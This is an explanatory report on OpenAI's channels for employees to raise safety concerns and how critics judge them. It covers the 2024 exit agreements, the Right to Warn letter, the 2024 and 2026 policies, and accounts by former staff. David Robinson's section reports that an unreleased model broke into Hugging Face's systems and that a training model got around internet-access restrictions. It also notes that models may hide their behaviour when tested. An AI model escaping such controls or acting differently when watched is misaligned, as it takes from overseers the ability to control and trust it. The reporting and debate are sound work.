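# OpenAI's internal channels for raising safety concerns, and how critics judge them

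## The 2024 dispute and OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's employees can raise concerns about the safety of its AI systems with a manager, human resources, or the legal or compliance teams. They can also use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline that takes anonymous reports. The company's whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy, prohibits retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion, against employees who raise concerns. A Safety and Security Committee oversees safety for the board of directors.

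Former employees, whistleblower groups and members of Congress doubt that these arrangements protect the people who use them or change what the company does. Their dispute with OpenAI became public in the spring and summer of 2024 and began with the contracts the company asked departing employees to sign.

### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox, described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It contained a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to the passages reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, even acknowledging that the agreement existed breached it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which could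 be worth millions of dollars.

The secrecy clause explains why outsiders had heard so little about this. The story came out largely because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on governance and forecasting, refused to sign the agreement. He resigned in April 2024 and disclosed his refusal on the forum LessWrong in May. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies, puts the equity he gave up at about 85% of his family's net worth. Press estimates of its value ranged from $1.7 million to $2 million. Kokotajlo wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism, even when it rests on public facts, while a confidentiality clause restricts disclosure of the company's private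 information, whether or not the disclosure is critical.

Piper's second article described how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign termination documents. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. One former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice anyway. The company then stopped talking about cancelling his equity and told him it could prevent him from selling it. This was also a serious threat, because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange.

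Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on the social network X the day after the first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents, adding, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Vox then published company papers that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Business Insider pointed to one from 10 April 2023 that had Altman's signature, and AIWI cites Vox's finding that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the clawback provisions. The signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause.

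On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It said it would also remove non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork and release former employees from the clauses they had accepted, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

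It is hard to say how many people this freed. Bloomberg wrote of "a majority" of past employees. AIWI counts five who have publicly confirmed their release, while an estimate on LessWrong suggests more than 500 may have signed. The gap is weak evidence, since most people have no reason to announce that a contract no longer applies to them. A clearer limit is that the message dealt with cancelling equity, while the threat Piper had described in her second article was about its sale.

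### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter to the companies building the most advanced AI. Press counts of the signatories were loose, but the list under the letter shows that eleven were current or former OpenAI employees at the time. Five former employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six, two former employees and all four current ones, signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, a former Google DeepMind employee, and Neel Nanda, who worked there at the time. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

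The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

1. To make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. To provide a "verifiably anonymous process" by which current and former employees can take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators, and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
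3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff may raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first request was aimed at contracts like the exit agreements. The second set a higher bar than a company hotline usually meets, because the process had to reach outside the company and "verifiably" implies that people can check their anonymity for themselves. In the fourth request, the signatories accepted that people should first use the kind of process described in the second, once an adequate one exists, but said they should remain free to go to the public until then. By that reasoning, a good enough internal channel would narrow the case for public disclosure.

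The requests rested on the argument that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account. The companies have private information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the risks are. They have only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they have financial reasons to avoid oversight. But confidentiality agreements allow employees to raise their concerns only with the companies that may be failing to address them.

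The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law does not close this gap because it centres on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who thinks the company has tested a powerful model too hastily, for example, may have no broken law to report. A case of roughly this sort surfaced a month later, when The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o into a week. In a later article carried by the Press Herald (2024), Post reporters described this as undermining a voluntary pledge that the company had made to the White House. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been "stressful for our teams".

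Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) was sympathetic to the letter but complained that its signatories offered few details. It acknowledged that their confidentiality agreements might explain this. Kokotajlo made one specific charge in the accompanying New York Times story, saying some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, but the charge later gained support. By August, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2024), Microsoft had reversed its denial and admitted to testing the model in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it.

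### The hotline and the committee

OpenAI replied on the day the letter appeared. Its full statement is in Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024). A spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and said the company had "avenues for employees to express their concerns". The statement named two, an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led jointly by board members and the company's safety leaders.

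Both already existed, so neither was a concession to the signatories. OpenAI (2026) says the Integrity Line opened in April 2024, while Kwon gave the date as March in a letter to senators that summer. On either date, the hotline opened before the Vox articles and the open letter. Four current employees therefore signed a request for an anonymous process when their employer already had an anonymous hotline. They may have thought it inadequate, or they may not have known about it. The Right to Warn letter does not mention it.

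OpenAI (2024) had announced the committee a week earlier, on 28 May, as a body that would make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. That oversight role could make the committee a useful destination for a concern, but OpenAI did not explain in its June statement how an employee would bring one to it.

The company also confirmed to Android Authority that it had released all former employees from non-disparagement agreements, a broader claim than its May statement, which had made an exception for mutual clauses. It did not relax its position on confidentiality, saying that discussion must not endanger the security of its technology and that disclosures could reach "bad actors" and damage the United States' lead in AI. OpenAI had therefore largely granted the first of the four requests, offered its hotline in answer to the second, and partly met the third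 by endorsing debate in general terms. It did not accept the fourth, which was to protect people who disclose confidential information as a last resort.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

"One or more" anonymous whistleblowers took the dispute to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates American securities markets. Through a lawyer, they filed a complaint and then, on 1 July, sent a letter to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* notes that Senator Chuck Grassley's office shared a copy with the press. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains that the SEC rule behind the complaint bars companies from impeding people who want to tell the agency about possible securities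 violations.

In *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. It also alleged that employees needed the company's consent to disclose confidential information to federal authorities, had to keep the agreements containing the violations secret, and had to waive the payments Congress created to reward successful whistleblowers. The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, impose fines, and make the company tell past and present staff about the violations and their right to report. It also asked the SEC to order OpenAI to correct its "culture of secrecy".

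This case was narrower than the one in the open letter and had a firmer legal basis. The SEC can act against a contract that keeps people from reporting securities violations, but it is not responsible for judging whether a model is dangerous. Even a complete victory would not have closed the gap that the thirteen signatories had described.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, OpenAI told the Post that its whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" (reports that the law shields) and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Outsiders could not check the first claim at the time because OpenAI did not publish the policy until October 2024. AIWI found no public disclosure of SEC action on the complaint.

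### The senators' letters and Kwon's answer

Five senators, four Democrats and an independent, wrote to Altman on 22 July. Most of their twelve questions dealt with testing and security, but several concerned employees. In the letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), they asked whether OpenAI would confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked whether it would give up other ways of penalising critics, such as shutting them out of "tender offers", the private sales in which staff can cash in their shares. Another question was whether OpenAI itself had the non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels it requires of its suppliers, and to whom those channels reported.

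Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except mutual ones, and pointed to the new Safety and Security Committee, which was then reviewing the company's processes (NDTV, 2024). The fullest record of what he said about the channels is a follow-up letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, who quoted his reply at length. He had told the senators that the Integrity Line let staff anonymously report concerns about AI safety or breaches of the law or company policy. He said the employee handbook described various ways to raise issues, prohibited harassment and retaliation, and stated that employees could report to any government agency. OpenAI had told staff in May that the non-disparagement provisions were void, and in July it had sent a further message and updated the relevant documents.

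After these assurances about what OpenAI's documents contain, the next two letters asked for the documents themselves and for figures. On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican, asked for the revised agreements. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed. His staff had already requested records twice in July, and a spokesperson told the Post that OpenAI had not yet provided them. OpenAI again told the Post that its policy protected the right to go to any government agency.

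Warren and Trahan wrote to OpenAI on 8 August. They first asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had gone up to the board, what had come of the reports, and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone who made one. They also asked whether the handbook or an employment agreement would prevail if the two conflicted, which was a sensible question because OpenAI's earlier contracts had been so restrictive.

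Their letter comes close to separating three questions that the rest of the 2024 dispute tended to treat as one. The first is whether a channel exists. OpenAI's replies mostly addressed this question, and documents can settle it. The second is whether the channel is safe to use, which depends on how people who complained have been treated as well as on a written ban on retaliation. OpenAI had recently threatened departing employees' equity, so it could not expect staff to rely on the written ban alone. The third is whether using the channel changes anything, such as a test, a safeguard or a launch date. A count of reports received would be only a start, because answering this question requires tracing particular warnings to the decisions that followed.

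## What the written policies promise

OpenAI (2024) published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. On 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) replaced it with a thirteen-page version, whose last four pages contain country-specific rules. OpenAI's website still presented this version in July 2026, and it appears to be the latest.

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Officers, employees and "extended workers", such as contract staff | Employees, interns, agents, contract staff and anyone else providing services; former employees only in the EU appendix |
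| Who takes reports | Managers, HR, the legal team, the Integrity Line | The same, plus the Compliance team, security investigators and, in some countries, a grievance committee |
| Anonymity | Staff may not seek out an anonymous reporter's identity | No such ban; OpenAI states that it cannot access identifying metadata |
| Retaliation | Forbidden, without a definition | Forbidden and defined, with an exception for "honest feedback or performance management" |
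| Outside reporting | Government agencies that enforce laws | The same, plus legislatures such as Congress; no need to tell OpenAI first |
| Route to the board | Audit Committee, for certain kinds of misconduct | Audit Committee for serious misconduct; Safety and Security Committee for safety concerns "as appropriate" |
| Deadlines | None | Some for Misconduct, none for AI Safety Concerns |

Most of the changes help the person who reports, but the new policy drops the ban on trying to identify an anonymous reporter. OpenAI instead offers a technical assurance that the Compliance team can question anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line, which takes spoken and written reports, without learning who they are. The line appears to run on an outside provider's platform, since Meta's hotline uses the same one. This arrangement makes it harder to trace a report through its metadata, but it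 doesn't prevent a manager from guessing the author from the content, which is a real risk when only a few people knew about the problem. The 2024 ban covered that kind of guessing. The new policy's table of contents lists a revision history that might have explained the omission, but the document does not contain one.

The new definition of retaliation is broad, covering dismissal and demotion as well as subtler treatment, such as a pattern of deliberately isolating someone. The policy also protects people who help a colleague report or who refuse to take part in misconduct. An employee needs a "reasonable belief" that something is wrong, so an honest mistake should still be protected. The policy makes an exception for performance management, which is understandable because a report should not make anyone immune from criticism of their work. But a company could punish a critic and call it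 performance management, and the policy does not explain how OpenAI would tell the two apart.

OpenAI distinguishes between raising a concern outside the company and revealing secrets. Employees may go to any competent public authority, including the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The policy does not extend this permission to journalists, outside researchers or campaign groups, and its examples of Misconduct include "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" and taking documents out of OpenAI's systems "unless protected by law". OpenAI says it restricts the disclosure of trade secrets because its technology is important to national security, and the restriction also covers former employees. An employee could therefore be protected for showing a document to the Attorney General but investigated for showing it to a safety researcher. *Fired OpenAI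 employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The three asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

European staff have somewhat more freedom to disclose concerns publicly. The EU appendix notes that the law may protect them in three situations: when an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, when the public faces imminent danger, or when going to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This comes close to the Right to Warn letter's fourth request, the one OpenAI did not accept in 2024.

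### A skipped test, reported two ways

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical ones. According to The Decoder, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development. Suppose an employee believes that OpenAI launched a model without a test the framework requires. Without that test, the company might not know which safeguards the model needs.

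If the employee alleges that someone skipped the test on purpose, the report concerns Misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it gives a credible allegation to an investigating team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. Barring extenuating circumstances, the employee gets an update within 30 days of the report, but OpenAI sets no time limit on the investigation itself.

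If the employee alleges only that the test did not happen, the report seems to count as an AI Safety Concern, since noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is the first example on OpenAI's list of such concerns. OpenAI prefers staff to raise them in ordinary discussions, saying that judging them takes a lot of context, but anyone can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance and subject-matter experts then examine whether the right people made, or are making, the decision with sufficient information. They can conclude that this is so or escalate the matter. OpenAI stresses that this is not a formal investigation. Compliance will tell the employee when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline for that.

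These procedures can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. If senior leaders knew the test was missing and launched anyway, a reviewer could find that the decision had "appropriate stakeholder involvement" and close the matter, while an investigator could find a deliberate breach of company policy. Evidence that the leaders were well informed would support both findings.

Much therefore depends on how OpenAI classifies the report. The employee can do little to influence that, because evidence of intent is likely to be in messages they have not seen and meetings they did not attend. The policy has no rule for a report that fits both descriptions, and it does not require OpenAI to open an investigation if a review finds signs of intent.

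The test of intent is new in the 2026 version. In 2024, OpenAI's examples of reportable concerns included any violation of company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI, whether deliberate or not. But the 2024 version sent complaints about "launches" to the teams responsible for them, so a report about a skipped test could have gone to the people who skipped it. The 2026 version at least puts Compliance between the person reporting and the team responsible.

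A breach of the law counts as Misconduct whether or not anyone intended it, and some testing commitments now have legal force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet obligations under Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, points out that failing to follow it can bring penalties in California. The coalition also considers it weaker than the Preparedness Framework, because it applies largely to models released outside the company and omits several of the older document's commitments. The employee would therefore need to know which document required the test, since intent would still matter if only the Preparedness Framework did. By August 2026 OpenAI was also rewriting that framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face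 breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### The two committees

When Compliance escalates an AI Safety Concern, it can send it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023 with the first version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023). The group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision, as The Decoder notes. Under the current framework, the group also determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so it has the expertise to understand a complaint about a missing test. However, it may have advised on the launch that the complaint concerns, in which case it would be reviewing its own work.

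The Safety and Security Committee has more power and is more independent of management, though it did not start that way. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, its four directors were Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior technical and policy staff were also members, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. The committee that OpenAI cited in its reply to the Right to Warn letter therefore included the chief executive and several people whose work a safety complaint might concern.

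In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent oversight committee of the board with the authority to delay launches (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, The Verge). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, became its chair. In October 2025 California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure (Fortune, 2025). The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. Not For Private Gain describes the committee as consisting only of part-time board members, which would exclude Altman and the staff who sat on it in 2024.

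The committee can require safeguards or halt a release. Kolter testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions. He said it had met no pushback. This is good evidence that a concern could change a launch date if it reaches the committee. But the reasons for the delays are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employee's report led to any of them.

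Critics doubt that the committee has the capacity or independence to do its job. The restructuring agreements oblige OpenAI to give the non-profit the resources and staff it reasonably needs, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone is employed to support the non-profit's oversight. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, all but two of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions, Kolter and Christiano, both serve on the committee, so it overlaps less with the company's board than the full Foundation board does.

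The main obstacle for an employee is that Compliance, working with the subject-matter experts, decides whether a concern goes to either body. The policy gives no criteria beyond "as appropriate", and the employee has no right to insist. In a survey published in December 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that whistleblowers could submit reports to a board member or board committee. But neither version of the policy lists such a channel.

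The Right to Warn letter requested a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. OpenAI's process falls short of this. Concerns reach the board only if Compliance passes them on. The process does not send them to regulators or an independent organisation, although employees are free to contact regulators separately. Employees cannot verify that their reports are anonymous, because the policy gives them no way to check its claim about metadata. Outside the EU, former employees have no clear place in the process.

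In November 2026 OpenAI moved slightly closer to involving independent experts when it engaged four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An employee could tell the assessors about a problem, but they are there to do research and have no stated duty to receive or follow up complaints.

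### How outsiders rate the policy

The most detailed outside review is AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI first measured the 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU's whistleblowing directive. Its reviewers included an employment lawyer and Wim Vandekerckhove, who led work on the international standard for such systems. AIWI sent the results to OpenAI's leadership and discussed them with the company. It judged that the new version significantly or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it had called critical: a stronger role for Compliance, a separate category for AI safety, and commitments to keep reporters informed. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the findings, so it is hard to say how much the criticism contributed.

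AIWI called the result the most comprehensive policy of any frontier AI company, in a preliminary assessment based only on the document. It praised the separate safety category, but that is also the one category with no investigation and no deadlines.

The policy also does not establish how independent Compliance is from the legal team, HR and executives. AIWI had criticised the 2024 version for relying on company lawyers, whose duty is to protect the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing function can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. If so, writing this into the policy could reassure staff. Employees who disagree with an outcome also cannot appeal it and have no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee.

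In the United States, most employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that an internal promise creates no enforceable right unless the company makes it binding. OpenAI has not made its promises binding. AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not show that internal reports are riskier than others, because most people may raise a problem at work before going elsewhere.

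California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, supplies some of what the policy lacks. AIWI finds that OpenAI meets the law's core requirements: an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation and the right to report outside. It finds no explicit commitment to four others:

- monthly updates to the whistleblower during an investigation
- quarterly reports on whistleblowing to officers and directors
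- a yearly notice to employees of their rights under the law
- a separate escalation process when the complaint involves senior leaders

OpenAI may do all of this in practice, and its legal duties apply even if the policy omits them. But the employee with the skipped test cannot tell from the policy whether they would get monthly updates during a review that OpenAI does not regard as an investigation, or who would handle the case if an executive had approved the launch. OpenAI appears to go further than the law in one respect, by opening its channel to all staff. SB 53's channel is for "covered employees", those responsible for addressing critical safety risks.

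OpenAI was the only one of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute compared in 2025 to have a public whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since published one that covers breaches of its own safety framework. AI companies are not usually open about these policies. When AIWI asked them to publish theirs, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which does not name the company.

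OpenAI compares less well on the content of its policy. In the institute's survey, OpenAI reported no timelines for handling reports, while Google DeepMind reported acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90, with a right to escalate if it missed these deadlines. OpenAI's 2026 policy narrows that gap only for Misconduct. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said that they protect former employees and cover misleading statements about what their AI can do. OpenAI claimed neither. These are the companies' own answers, and outsiders cannot check Google DeepMind's because its policy is unpublished.

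The text of OpenAI's policy is available, so the company's description of it can be checked. The institute asked companies whether they protect disclosures to regulators, journalists and civil society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the highest rating, "Full", but the passage it quoted in support covers only disclosures to government agencies.

The policy alone cannot show whether Compliance meets its two-day target, how often it escalates safety concerns or what happens to people after they report. AIWI found no performance indicators in the policy and no commitment to report on the system's use to the board, employees or the public. Warren and Trahan had asked for such figures in August 2024. Koch (2026), who helps lead AIWI, was more critical in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, nine months after AIWI's largely favourable review. Koch argued that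 OpenAI's latest dismissals exposed the danger of letting AI companies police themselves.

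## What people who worked there said

Former employees can describe how managers treated people who disagreed with them, which a written policy cannot show. Some say that staff could not speak freely or that nobody listened, and a trustworthy hotline might help with that. Others say that leaders listened and then decided against them. A hotline does little for those people, because the leaders already knew what they thought.

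The best-known critics of 2024 left before they could make much use of the channels OpenAI now cites. William Saunders left in February. Daniel Kokotajlo left in April, the month OpenAI says it opened its Integrity Line hotline, and Jan Leike left in May, two weeks before the company announced its Safety and Security Committee. They describe how OpenAI's leaders set priorities, and say little about whether the hotline or the committee works.

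### Jan Leike

Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems more capable than humans. Leike resigned on 14 May 2024 and explained why on X three days later. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote his best-known line, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that he and OpenAI's leaders had long disagreed about priorities, and that the dispute had reached "a breaking point".

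This is a complaint about being overruled. Leike ran a prominent team and had evidently argued with the people who could change its priorities.

According to The Decoder, Jan Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and had found its research harder and harder to do. He based his well-known criticism of the whole company's safety culture on this experience. He was very well placed to describe his own team, but less well placed to judge others, such as the people who test products before release.

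Leike's charge that his team was short of computing power carries weight because OpenAI had publicly promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Fortune later reported that the team never received what it was promised. Without that promise, a shortage would prove little, since most AI researchers want more computing power than they get.

Altman replied on X that he was sad to see Leike go. He agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, followed with a longer post that he and Altman both signed. They defended OpenAI's record of preparing for safe releases and argued that nobody had a proven method for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks. In these posts, neither man disputed what Leike had written about computing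 power. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that week and folded its work into other research.

Sutskever, who had led the team with Leike, resigned on the same day and sounded far more hopeful. In his farewell post, he said he expected OpenAI's AGI to be "both safe and beneficial". His opinion should count for as much as Leike's, but the post is weak evidence of what he thought, as is any kind farewell from that month, because OpenAI's exit agreements still forbade criticism.

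Leike ended his posts by telling OpenAI's employees that he believed they could make the cultural change the company needed.

### Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright

Kokotajlo left OpenAI after two years because, according to AIWI, he increasingly felt that the company was giving up safety for speed. In June 2024 he wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly" in trying to build AGI. That is a prediction, and people who saw the same events could reasonably disagree with it. AIWI's case study does not describe any formal complaint he made before leaving.

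That August, he told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. His complaint is about limits on what researchers could say publicly, and they might still have been free to say the same things internally.

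Miles Brundage also described limits on publishing, though much more gently than the person who called them a chilling effect. Brundage advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he also led a team that considered policies for the company and for society. He left in October 2024 after more than six years, saying in his farewell essay that he wanted to be more independent and to publish more freely. He thought it reasonable for a company to review what its staff publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules on this, but the constraints had become too much for him.

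Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, the leaders had heard this warning and broadly agreed with it. He acknowledged that whether they were doing enough about it was a separate question.

Saunders, a research engineer, left OpenAI after three years and testified to the US Senate in September 2024. He told the senators he had lost faith in the company to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. According to AIWI's summary, he warned that companies are racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe, and called for stronger oversight and whistleblower protection.

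As a specific example, he told them that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This is among the most useful statements any former employee has made, because he could observe the weaknesses in his own work and an auditor with access to the company's records could check his claim. It does not establish whether anyone had reported the weaknesses internally or, if so, how quickly OpenAI dealt with them.

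Carroll Wainwright, who worked on alignment and left in June 2024, was more worried about the company's governance. According to AIWI, he said his faith in OpenAI's non-profit structure had "significantly waned", and he doubted that the board could control the commercial business and put the mission ahead of profit. The board is the last stop for an internal warning, which achieves little if the board cannot enforce its decision. The Safety and Security Committee later gained the power to delay launches, which addresses some of his concern.

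### David Robinson

Robinson criticised a system he had helped to build. He was at OpenAI for three and a half years, until the autumn of 2026, so unlike the critics of 2024 he had worked alongside the current channels. He led transparency work on the safety team. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article that summarises his resignation essay at length, adds that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches.

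In the essay, published in The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken", and he repeated this a week later in an NPR interview, Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). He objected specifically to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". The company has to have failures in order to learn from them, and Robinson argued that they grow as the systems become more capable, and that one of them could eventually be impossible to undo.

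For that last step, Robinson relied on Paul Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation's new director. Christiano had written that rapid progress in AI created a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson concluded that if Christiano was right, companies could no longer rely on trial and error and had to get things nearly right on the first attempt.

His main example was an incident in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone at OpenAI knowing. OpenAI then tightened its safeguards, but they failed again when a model in training got around the restrictions on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down automatically, as it should have.

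These examples only partly fit Robinson's argument, because neither model had been released and so iterative deployment in the strict sense cannot explain what went wrong. They do support his broader point that OpenAI tends to find the gaps in its safeguards when a model gets through them. Supporters of iterative deployment usually argue that companies learn from small failures now how to prevent large ones later. Robinson's objection is strongest if the next failure might not be small, and that depends on the technology as much as on OpenAI's culture.

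Robinson wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several layers of backup and slow, detailed planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or managing risk in the financial system. He could speak only for the colleagues he knew, but he oversaw 12 safety reports and would probably have met such people if they had been involved in launches. He also wanted a new science of alignment before anyone built much stronger models, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested and disguise its behaviour.

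In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the departing staffer makes a different complaint from Leike's. He praises his former colleagues, who "try to make good choices", but says the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He mainly objected to the pace and the missing expertise, which are hard to fix through a complaints process. If someone raised an AI Safety Concern about a rushed launch, the launch could still pass the Compliance team's review because everyone involved met OpenAI's own standard for being well informed, even if none of them had ever run a safety programme at an airline.

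In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of these improvements are the kind Robinson had described, made after something went wrong, and they do not address his point about expertise.

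OpenAI could have given a better answer by citing its decision that same week to shelve the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had failed the company's safety tests. Canceling a launch over test results is some of what Robinson asked for, though nothing public indicates that an employee's warning led to the decision.

### Accounts of open debate

Some of the most favourable testimony comes from three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. Korbak and colleagues wrote to the company's oversight bodies that, until then, they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". OpenAI had also encouraged them to draw on the expertise of independent safety organisations. They called this openness part of what made the company special.

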